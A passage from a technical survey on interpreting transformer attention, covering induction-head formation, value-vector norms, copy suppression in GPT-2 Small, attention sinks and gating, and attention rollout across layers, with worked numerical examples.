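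Learning to answer with a label from the prompt does seem to help. Reddy made this strategy useless by allowing only eight labels and putting all of them in every prompt. Only two of six runs then learned the task, and the others settled into a worse solution. The test changes the task along with the learning process, but a simplified version of the model explains the result. The classifier's preference for the correct label over the other labels in the prompt is

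$$z = c_3\,\frac{e^{y} - 1}{e^{y} + 2N},$$

where $c_3$ is the strength with which the classifier turns an attended label into a prediction. Suppose that $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ all start at zero. Changing $c_1$ has no effect while $c_2$ is zero, and changing $c_2$ has no effect while $c_3$ is zero, so only $c_3$ can start to move. With 32 possible labels, its initial gradient has a size of 0.044. With eight it is exactly zero, and the model is stuck until some random disturbance moves it.

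As in the one-layer analysis by Zucchet and colleagues, attention to the correct label can therefore jump only after the output weights have changed, and no attention score measures those weights.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses an even smaller task. Each prompt shows two handwritten characters with random labels and then repeats one of the characters as the query. The model has two attention layers, with eight heads in the second, and no MLPs. Singh and colleagues score a head by the query's attention weight on the correct label minus its weight on the other label.

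Subtracting the weight on the incorrect label from the weight on the correct one removes attention that a head gives to labels in general. For example, a head with a weight of 0.5 on each label scores 0, even though all its attention is on labels. However, a head with weights of 0.30 on the correct label and 0 on the incorrect one gets the same score as a head with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, although the first puts all of its label attention on the correct label and the second puts only 65% there.

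The loss first plateaued with accuracy at about 50%, because the model was choosing randomly between the two labels in the prompt. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%, and the heads' scores rose with it. All eight heads developed some preference for the correct label, and Head 3 developed it first and most strongly.

Singh and colleagues trained the model again with only one second-layer head active, once for each head. Every head learned the task alone, though somewhat later than the full model did, so the eight rising curves don't show that the model needs several induction heads. Head 1, the second to emerge in the full model, was the third slowest on its own. A head's curve therefore depends partly on what the other heads are learning.

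Few-shot prompts for language models often contain no exact match. If a prompt lists France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then gives Italy, Italy has not appeared earlier, so there is no token after it to attend to. An analyst has to define a looser group of matching tokens, such as the labels of examples in the same category. Olsson and colleagues tested a head this way with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would have placed about 25% there, if the four categories were equally common. The same head has a matching score of 0.94 on random tokens.

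A head can therefore match both exact tokens and categories, but the induction score measures only exact matches. Averages over whole examples, such as those in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, don't show how much of the attention goes to the labels.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

To find out what causes the jump, Singh and colleagues introduced a method called clamping. From the first training step, they held chosen activations at the values of a working circuit and let gradient descent train everything else. They used a model with only Head 3 active in the second layer. In the table, "matching" means attending to the correct label, and "copying" means turning that label into the prediction.

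| Part that is correct from the start | Part still to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention weights | The rest of the circuit | Nearly the same shape |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
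| The whole previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Researchers often use previous-token attention to track the formation of induction heads, but giving a model perfect previous-token attention hardly changed the shape of its loss curve. In the experiment where the model had only copying left to learn, it attended to the correct label from the first step, but its loss was still high. Neither attention pattern was enough on its own to produce the improvement in loss.

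Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the match and the copying. Their explanation works even if each part is a single number. Suppose a model must learn numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product is 1, with the loss $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$. Under gradient flow, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\dot a = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

so it barely moves while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all three start at 0.1, their product takes 9.1 units of time to reach 0.5. With $c$ fixed at 1, it takes 2.3 units. With both $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, it takes 0.6 units, and the plateau disappears. Each part would learn quickly alone, but each has to wait for the others.

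Clamping can also explain differences in timing. Increasing the number of either character classes or labels delayed the jump. With the other two parts clamped, more classes slowed the learning of the match but not of the copying, while more labels slowed the copying but not the match. An attention curve from ordinary training would show both delays, but it would not show that the delay from adding labels came from the part of the circuit that processes the label after the head has attended to it.

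In the recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, the time the model needed grew with vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the vocabulary multiplied that time by about 1.7. A larger vocabulary might slow the matching, the copying or both, and only a test such as clamping could separate these effects.

The clamping results come from a small attention-only model, and the method requires knowing the circuit in advance. To clamp the previous-token head's output, Singh and colleagues had to separate it from the rest of the residual stream, which made the second layer's task simpler than in ordinary training. The step counts are therefore weak evidence of how long each part would take in a language model.

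### Penalising an attention pattern during training

An experimenter can discourage a particular attention pattern without knowing the full circuit. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its score counts the words whose largest attention weight connects them to the word they depend on grammatically, such as a subject to its verb, using the best head for each type of relation. Because the score depends only on which weight is largest, a weight of 0.3 on the correct word counts as a full success if all the others are smaller, while a weight of 0.4 counts as a failure if another is 0.45.

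During training, this score rises abruptly and levels off while the loss is still falling steeply. Soon afterwards, the model suddenly improves on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to slightly altered ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the improvement may depend on the attention pattern, but in Reddy's experiments general attention to labels also came first and turned out not to be necessary.

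Comparing models also doesn't show that more of this attention leads to better performance. Aoyama and Wilcox report no significant correlation between the attention score and the BLiMP score across 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points. Some of this attention might still be necessary, since all 25 models may have had enough of it.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* therefore proposes a penalty that acts on the attention weights directly:

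$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} a_{ij},$$

where the sum covers pairs of words that stand in a grammatical dependency. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern, and a negative one encourages it. Aoyama and Wilcox applied the penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models. The attention score became very low, and BLiMP scores fell too. They also built a matching penalty for induction, which discourages attention to successors in repeated random sequences. It brought the induction score almost to zero and reduced the gain from longer texts.

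These experiments are stronger evidence than the training curves, because the experimenter changed the attention and the ability changed with it. But the model may have lost more than the suppressed pattern. Vig and Belinkov found that neighbouring words are often linked by a syntactic dependency, so the syntactic penalty also discourages attention to the previous token, which an induction circuit needs. A penalty on randomly chosen pairs at the same distances would help to separate the effect of grammar from that of position. In deeper models, information about a word can also reach the query through other positions, so a score near zero would not prove that the model had stopped using that word.

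The syntactic penalty generally improved the models' fit to human reading times at the end of training. The induction penalty had mixed results, worsening the fit on one of the four collections at both strengths tested. The fit had peaked at about the time the induction score jumped, but preventing that jump did not reliably prevent the decline that followed.

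## What an attended token contributes: value vectors and attention sinks

The induction score and similar measures record where a head attends, but not what it adds to the residual stream. In the one-layer model this made no difference, because the fixed value path passed on every label unchanged. In a trained head, the value and output matrices can shrink a token's vector, enlarge it or reverse its direction, so the attention weight alone doesn't determine the size or direction of the token's contribution.

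Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ and $a_j$ for the attention weight on it. The head adds

$$\sum_j a_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O ,$$

where $W^V$ and $W^O$ are the value and output matrices and $b^V$ is a constant vector that some models include. The transformed value $f(x_j)$ is what the head would add if token $j$ had all the attention.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Their value vectors have two coordinates, and only the first raises the score of the correct answer.

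| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value | Its length | Weighted vector | Weighted length | Effect on the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.27, 0.36) | 0.45 | +0.27 |
| B | 0.1 | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Head's output | 1.0 | | | (−0.03, 0.76) | 0.76 | −0.03 |

Token B has a ninth of token A's attention weight, but its transformed value vector is ten times as long, so its contribution is slightly larger. Token A raises the answer's score, and token B lowers it by nearly the same amount.

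### The weighted norm

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the token's transformed value. They ran BERT, a masked language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed values. In an average head, the standard deviation of $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ was 22% of its mean, so for most tokens the weight is a fair guide to the size of the contribution. But in the most variable head, the longest transformed value was 13 times the length of the shortest (12.66 against 0.96), enough for a reversal like the one in the table.

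Attention weights are a very poor guide to how much BERT's special tokens contribute, such as the separator that marks the end of each paragraph. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that separators receive very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues guessed that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add. The norms support this guess. Heads that give separators more weight tend to give them shorter transformed values, so separators contribute little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

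Frequent words also had short transformed values. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for the attention weight. If other models treat frequent words the same way, extra attention to them should change little. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a result of this kind. Adding 2 to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation raised the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no benefit, and two other models showed mixed or slightly harmful effects. The test was weak, though. Within a single head, adding 2 multiplies the odds of attending to these tokens by 7.4, so a rise of 24% is surprisingly small unless they already had over three quarters of the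 attention. The Llama results also rest on two random seeds per model.

Translation allows an independent check, because people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained five German-to-English models and matched each English word the decoder had just read to the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest weighted norm. In the best layer, the alignment error was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two standard alignment programs. Averaged over all layers, the error was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with norms, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure.

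One weakness of the weighted norm is that adding the same vector $c$ to every transformed value can reverse the ranking of the tokens. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this addition changes the head's output by exactly $c$, however the head distributes its attention. With $c = (0, -4)$, the weighted norms in the table become 3.25 for token A and 0.30 for token B. The term $b^V W^O$ in the definition of $f$ is such a constant. Subtracting the prompt's average transformed value from each transformed value would remove it.

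Norms also don't account for cancellation between vectors. The two norms in the table sum to 0.95, but the output's norm is only 0.76. For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues sum a token's weighted vectors across the heads of a layer before taking the norm.

### The effect on the answer's logit

To measure direction, an analyst needs a direction that matters for the prediction. A language model's final matrix gives every token in the vocabulary an output logit, a raw score that a softmax then turns into a next-token probability. (This is a different quantity from the attention logit.) The matrix contains one vector $u_t$ for each vocabulary token $t$, its unembedding vector. Leaving out the final normalisation, the direct contribution of prompt token $j$ to the output logit of $t$ is

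$$a_j\, f(x_j) \cdot u_t .$$

This is the logit projection, and the last column of the table shows an example. It can be positive or negative, and the contributions of all prompt tokens add up exactly to the head's total.

The sign matters greatly for the head that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, study in GPT-2 Small. They call it L10H7, for layer 10, head 7, counting from zero. It attends to a token in order to make that token less likely as the next word:

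1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will repeat one already in the prompt. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because its query matches the token that the model currently predicts.
3. Its output lowers the output logit of "love".

This can help the model even if the head doesn't change the logit of "war". Suppose "love" has a logit of 3 and "war" a logit of 2, and all other tokens together are as likely as "war". Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 raises the probability of "war" from 0.21 to 0.42.

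Part of the evidence comes from the model's parameters. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the key that matched most strongly was that of the same token. The match was much weaker when the query was the token's ordinary input representation, so the head does more than detect repeated words.

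When L10H7 attended strongly to a token in real text, 78% of the time that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. McDougall and colleagues also sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affects most, and 80% of the sample showed all three steps.

The figure of 76.9% is a measure of how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. McDougall and colleagues kept the head's contributions only from the 5% of prompt tokens that the model most strongly predicted to come next. From these contributions, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

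$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism only}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect replaced by its average}}} = 0.769 .$$

Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the choice of tokens gave 95.2%. Most of the unexplained part therefore lies in the head's output rather than its choice of tokens. But the test leaves the attention weights on the remaining tokens unchanged, so it does not explain how strongly the head attends to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict exactly when suppression occurs or how strong it is.

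Attention weights alone don't show whether a head copies a token or suppresses it. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and predicts it. A copy-suppressing head in a later layer then attends to the same token and lowers its logit. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 has the highest score of all heads for this reversed form of induction.

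The logit projection also has limits. In the "love" and "war" example, the head's projection on the correct answer is zero even though the answer's probability doubles, so the projection should also cover the answer's main competitors. The projection also captures only what a head writes directly to the output. This works for L10H7, because most of its effect on the loss is direct, but it would be nearly useless for the previous-token head in an induction circuit, which acts through a later head. The final normalisation adds further error because it divides by the size of the whole vector, so each contribution depends on all the others.

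### Self-repair

Copy suppression also hides the importance of other heads. If a head that copies a name stops working, L10H7 has less to suppress, so the model's prediction of that name weakens by less than the copying head contributed. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for damage to earlier ones.

McDougall and colleagues measured it on sentences that name two people and describe one giving something to the other. For example, if John and Mary go shopping and Mary hands over some milk, the recipient should be "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy "John" to the output. McDougall and colleagues removed the output of all three and recorded how much each later component changed its contribution to the gap between the logits of "John" and "Mary". L10H7 and a second suppressing head, L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the total change.

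Much of the rest came from backup heads, which pay little attention to the names while the name movers work but copy the names more strongly when the name movers fail. The unembedding direction of "John" only partly explains the response of the suppressing heads and hardly explains the response of the backup heads. The 39% applies to this type of sentence in one small model. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia.

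### Why softmax attention produces sinks

BERT's separators are an early example of attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but contribute little information. Sinks became prominent through a practical failure in processing long texts. A language model can save memory and compute by keeping only the most recent tokens, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports a perplexity of 5,158 with a window of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this score is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 5,158 tokens. Also keeping the first tokens of the text restored the model's performance, regardless of their meaning.

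The softmax may explain why removing such uninformative tokens does so much damage. If a sink has 80% of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by five. When the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about five times as large, and later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

A head needs a sink because its weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. It could spread the weight over many tokens whose values cancel, but it is simpler to put the weight on one token with a very small value. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how small. If the sink has at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then

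$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon} .$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, no value vector is longer than 1, and the head's output is no longer than 0.05, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.105.

Some tasks require a softmax model to have an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model must combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Any softmax model that solves this task has a sink, however it was trained. A model that replaces the softmax with a ReLU, so that its attention weights have no fixed total, can solve the task without one.

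This explains why sinks exist, but not why the first token so often becomes one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the mask that stops language models from attending to later tokens. Every position can attend to the first token, and later tokens never change its vector, which makes it a convenient sink. The mask cannot be the whole explanation, since BERT has no such mask and still develops sinks.

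### What a sink contributes

The simplest account is that a sink lets a head add almost nothing to its output. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this benefits the whole model by preventing over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar. The two accounts are compatible, since a head that adds almost nothing also does little mixing between positions.

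A different view is that some sinks do pass on information. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found sinks that do and sinks that contribute little in the same network, with similar attention patterns. In the early and middle layers of DINOv2-G, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

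They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the final layer. Setting a low-value sink's value to zero had little effect, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted the final layer. The attention weight on a token is the rate at which the head's output changes with that token's value, so a heavily weighted token with a value near zero contributes almost nothing, yet changing its value can greatly change the output. For broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero had a much larger effect than replacing it with the sink value from another image, which suggests that these sinks mostly add a fixed vector and carry little information about the particular image.

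In a language model that cannot attend to later tokens, the value vector of a sink at the first position contains no information from the rest of the prompt. If every text opens with the same token, that vector is always the same. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis according to which sinks encode global information that shapes the output, but at the first position of such a model, that information cannot be a summary of the prompt. The sink's contribution can still vary in size because the query determines how much weight the sink receives.

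### Gates and learned sink logits

If heads use sinks to add nothing, a model with another way to add nothing should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the query position:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta) .$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the input to the attention layer, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. They trained 15-billion-parameter models with several versions of the gate.

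| Gate | Attention on the first token | Mean gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 6.026 |
| On the output, one value per coordinate | 4.8% | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one value per head | 7.3% | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 0.335 | 5.917 |
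| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can come close to zero, depends on the query and is separate for each head. A gate needs these properties to do what a sink does, so the pattern is strong evidence that most sink attention in these models served to suppress output. In Qiu and colleagues' figures, the shared gate and the gate on the values each reduce attention to the first token by about a third, although their paper says that neither gate reduces it.

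Sinks often occur together with massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in a token's vector, but do not depend on them. The gate on the values cut the average largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token. Removing the sink also does not explain most of the improvement in perplexity, since the shared gate achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement with six times as much attention on the first token.

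It is less certain that gates work as well elsewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence covers only models with up to 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, short of the models now in use. Fesser and colleagues found that gating in an image model eliminated the low-value sinks but raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

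A learned sink logit is a more direct solution. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add one learned number $b$ per head to the softmax, as if there were an extra token with a value of zero:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_i e^{s_i}} .$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1 because, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the extra token's share and does not rescale the rest.

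*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compared models with and without a sink logit. At 350 million parameters, the standard model put 11% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was 0.36 times as long as those of later tokens. In the model with a sink logit, the first token received 0.7% of attention and its value vector was of normal length, while the sink logit took 53%. In gpt-oss-20b, the sink logit takes 34% to 48% of attention.

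The gap between 11% and 53% suggests that standard models also suppress output through tokens other than the first. Wang found that the quarter of tokens with the shortest values in each head received 46% of the attention in the standard model and 13% in the model with a sink logit. This attention made the standard model more sensitive to changes in those values. When Wang added unrelated content to them, the loss rose by 0.119 nats in the standard model and by only 0.015 in the model with a sink logit.

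A sink logit may not replace everything a first-token sink does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that the extra token in gpt-oss has no value vector, so it cannot add a fixed vector, and hypothesises that these models still use massive activations at the first token to do so. Wang found that the first token of gpt-oss-20b has a value vector of normal length, which is consistent with this hypothesis but does not test it.

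### Attention mass with and without the sink

A sink with weight $s$ multiplies the attention mass on every feature by $1-s$. The table adds a sink to the earlier example of a 60-token prompt in which six tokens match the query with a logit advantage of 5.14. It uses two average sink weights from the ungated model of Qiu and colleagues, 0.467 over all layers and 0.83 in layer 21.

| Sink's weight | Mass on matching tokens | Mass on other content tokens | Log-odds ratio, sink counted as a non-matching token | Matching mass after renormalising |
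|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.14 | 0.95 |
| 0.467 | 0.51 | 0.027 | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The logits of the 60 content tokens are the same in every row. An analyst who saw the mass fall from 0.95 to 0.16 during training might conclude that the head had stopped matching, even though only the sink had grown. Renormalising by dividing each weight by $1-s$ recovers the original mass. The sink does not affect the pairwise comparison of features used earlier.

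Renormalising is justified when the question is which content tokens the head prefers, and the sink is not itself one of the tokens under study. For a learned sink logit, this is exact. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a single gate,

$$a_j = g\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_i e^{s_i}} ,$$

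so dividing by $g$ gives back the ordinary weights.

Renormalising is not justified when the question is how much the matching tokens contribute. A head with 0.99 of its attention on a sink and 0.0095 on matching tokens also has a renormalised mass of 0.95, but it passes on only a hundredth of what it would without the sink. If the sink broadcasts, renormalising also leaves out the sink's contribution to the head's output. Similarly, in a gated model, each token's contribution should be multiplied by the gate, since a head can put nearly all its attention on matching tokens while its gate is close to zero.

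Averaging renormalised attention across prompts can also mislead. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on the sink and 0.01 on matching tokens in one prompt, while in another there is no sink and matching tokens get 0.5. Renormalising each prompt over its content tokens and then averaging gives 0.75, although matching tokens received only 0.505 of all the attention that went to content tokens. The average weights both prompts equally, even though the head contributed almost nothing in the first. Reporting the sink's weight alongside the renormalised mass would show this difference between the prompts.

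Removing only the first token may also leave much of the problem, because Wang found a lot of attention on other tokens with short values. With the weighted norm, the analyst doesn't have to decide which tokens are sinks, because any token with a short transformed value gets a low score, whatever its position.

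## Following attention through several layers

The measures so far credit prompt token $i$ with whatever a head receives from position $i$. This is correct only in the first layer, before any head has mixed content from other positions into the vectors.

### A two-layer example

Take three tokens with perpendicular embeddings $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of equal length, the third being the query token. In layer 1, position 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 1 and 0.1 to itself, while positions 1 and 3 attend only to themselves. Suppose the value and output matrices of this layer simply multiply each vector by 4. Once the head has added its output to the residual stream, position 2 holds

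$$x_2 + 4\,(0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2) = 3.6\,x_1 + 1.4\,x_2 .$$

In layer 2, the query position's attention weights are 1 for position 2 and 0 for position 1, and the head outputs position 2's vector unchanged. Yet 72% of that output comes from token 1. If the multiplier in layer 1 were 0.25 instead of 4, token 1's share would be 18%, even though the attention weights in both layers would stay the same.

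### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back to the prompt tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, has four steps:

1. In each layer $\ell$, average the attention weights over all heads. Row $i$ of the resulting matrix $P^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position.
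2. Average this matrix with the identity matrix, $\hat P^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 P^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I$, to account for the residual connection, which keeps each position's existing vector.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, $R = \hat P^{(L)} \cdots \hat P^{(1)}$. This adds up all the paths from a prompt token to a final position, with each path counting as the product of its weights.
4. Read off the row of $R$ that belongs to the query position.

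In the example, the second row of $\hat P^{(1)}$ is (0.45, 0.55, 0) and the third is (0, 0, 1). The third row of $\hat P^{(2)}$ is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the query's row of $R$ is

$$0.5\,(0.45,\ 0.55,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.225,\ 0.275,\ 0.5).$$

| Quantity at the query position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
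| Actual share, layer-1 multiplier of 4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Actual share, layer-1 multiplier of 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Rollout detects token 1, which does not show up at all in the weights of layer 2. But it ranks token 1 below token 2 for every value of the multiplier, and the shares it assigns are exact only when the multiplier is 1.

Attention flow treats the entries of $\hat P$ as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow between the query position and one prompt token at a time. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The flows to the three tokens are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.5, so the method hardly distinguishes them. They do not sum to 1 because each calculation can use the full capacity of the network. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof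 that attention flows are Shapley values (a standard way in game theory to divide a total among contributors) and that raw attention weights cannot be. This makes the division of the flow consistent, but it does not correct for an attention graph that misrepresents what the model does.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so in this model the first layer alone did about as well as tracing all six. Rollout's strong result did not carry over to BERT. On similar grammatical tasks,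 *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports that raw attention aggregated by rollout had a correlation of −0.10 before fine-tuning and −0.07 after.

### Where rollout's assumptions fail

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it in effect assumes that heads pass on every vector without changing its length or direction. BERT's separators are a clear exception because their value vectors are short. Rollout also cannot represent a head that subtracts, such as the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, because rollout's entries cannot be negative.

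The weight of one half for the residual connection is a guess too. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual balance. Layer normalisation divides the summed vector at a position by a single number, so once that number is known, the normalised output splits exactly into one vector per input position. They call the part from other positions $c$ and the part from the position itself $o$, and define the mixing ratio as

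$$r = \frac{\lVert c \rVert}{\lVert c \rVert + \lVert o \rVert}.$$

In BERT-base, the mean mixing ratio was 18.8%. It would be 97.1% if calculated from attention weights alone and 48.6% under rollout's assumption. The measured ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no fixed value would be accurate throughout. Larger models mixed less per layer, with a ratio of 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

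The error compounds with depth. If 12 layers each keep 81.2% of the vector at a position, about 8% of the original remains at the end. If they each keep 51.4%, as rollout implies, only 0.03% remains by that route. (Norms are not exactly shares, so these figures are rough.)

Averaging attention over heads hides which head contributed most to the output. Suppose one of eight heads puts 0.9 of its attention on a matching token, while the other seven attend to a sink with a value of zero. The average weight on the matching token is 0.11, although that token supplies nearly all of the layer's output. Abnar and Zuidema also describe a single-head version, but it still combines all the heads in the layers below. An induction head relies on the output of one particular previous-token head, and averaging can easily hide this connection.

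Rollout leaves out the MLPs, or feed-forward layers. MLPs don't move information between positions, but they can amplify one part of the information mixed together at a position and erase another. An MLP neuron may also activate only when content from two tokens occurs together, and then there is no correct way to divide its output between the tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema point out that masking later tokens in language models biases attention towards early ones. If every position in a three-token prompt spreads its attention evenly over itself and the earlier positions, rollout gives the first token 94% of the last position's total after 12 layers. An analyst should therefore compare a high rollout value for an early token with the value that uniform attention would produce.

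Rollout returns the same shares whichever answer the analyst wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) starts from a chosen output and uses gradients to propagate relevance backwards, so each possible answer gets its own map. Rollout does include residual connections, but gives them a fixed weight. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, is therefore not quite right to attribute rollout's poor results on images partly to its ignoring them.

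### How much of a token remains at its own position

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the hidden vector at a position in BERT still identifies the token that entered there. They trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the same sentence belonged to the original token. In the last layer, it did for 93% of tokens.

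They also measured how much each input token contributes to the hidden vector. For each token, they calculated how strongly a small change in its input embedding affects the vector, then divided by the total over all inputs. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor. In the last two layers, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

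These results are compatible because identifying a token in a sentence requires only a distinctive trace of it. With 58 tokens in an average example, a contribution of 10.7% is about six times an equal share. The identification test was also fairly easy, since the embeddings to be recovered included position information. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of this information after layer 3, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, so they may misstate how much of a vector would disappear without a given token.

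BERT may also be a poor guide to models that predict the next token. According to Mondal and Jagtap, Voita and colleagues found that these models lose information about past input as they build up a prediction, while masked language models like BERT lose token identity in early layers and reconstruct it near the end. Brunner and colleagues used a different measure and saw no such recovery in BERT, where tokens became gradually harder to identify in deeper layers.

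A model can be designed so that its deep heads pass on information from the attended token alone. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, replaced the value vectors in the last third of layers with vectors that depend only on the token at that position. In a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, computing these values from the token's original embedding lowered the loss from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. Taking the values of every layer from the first layer raised it to 0.872. Deep layers can apparently do without mixed values, but this does not mean that the values in standard models are unmixed. In the new design, the keys still come from the mixed vectors, so context affects where a head attends.

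### Measuring mixing with the rest of the layer included

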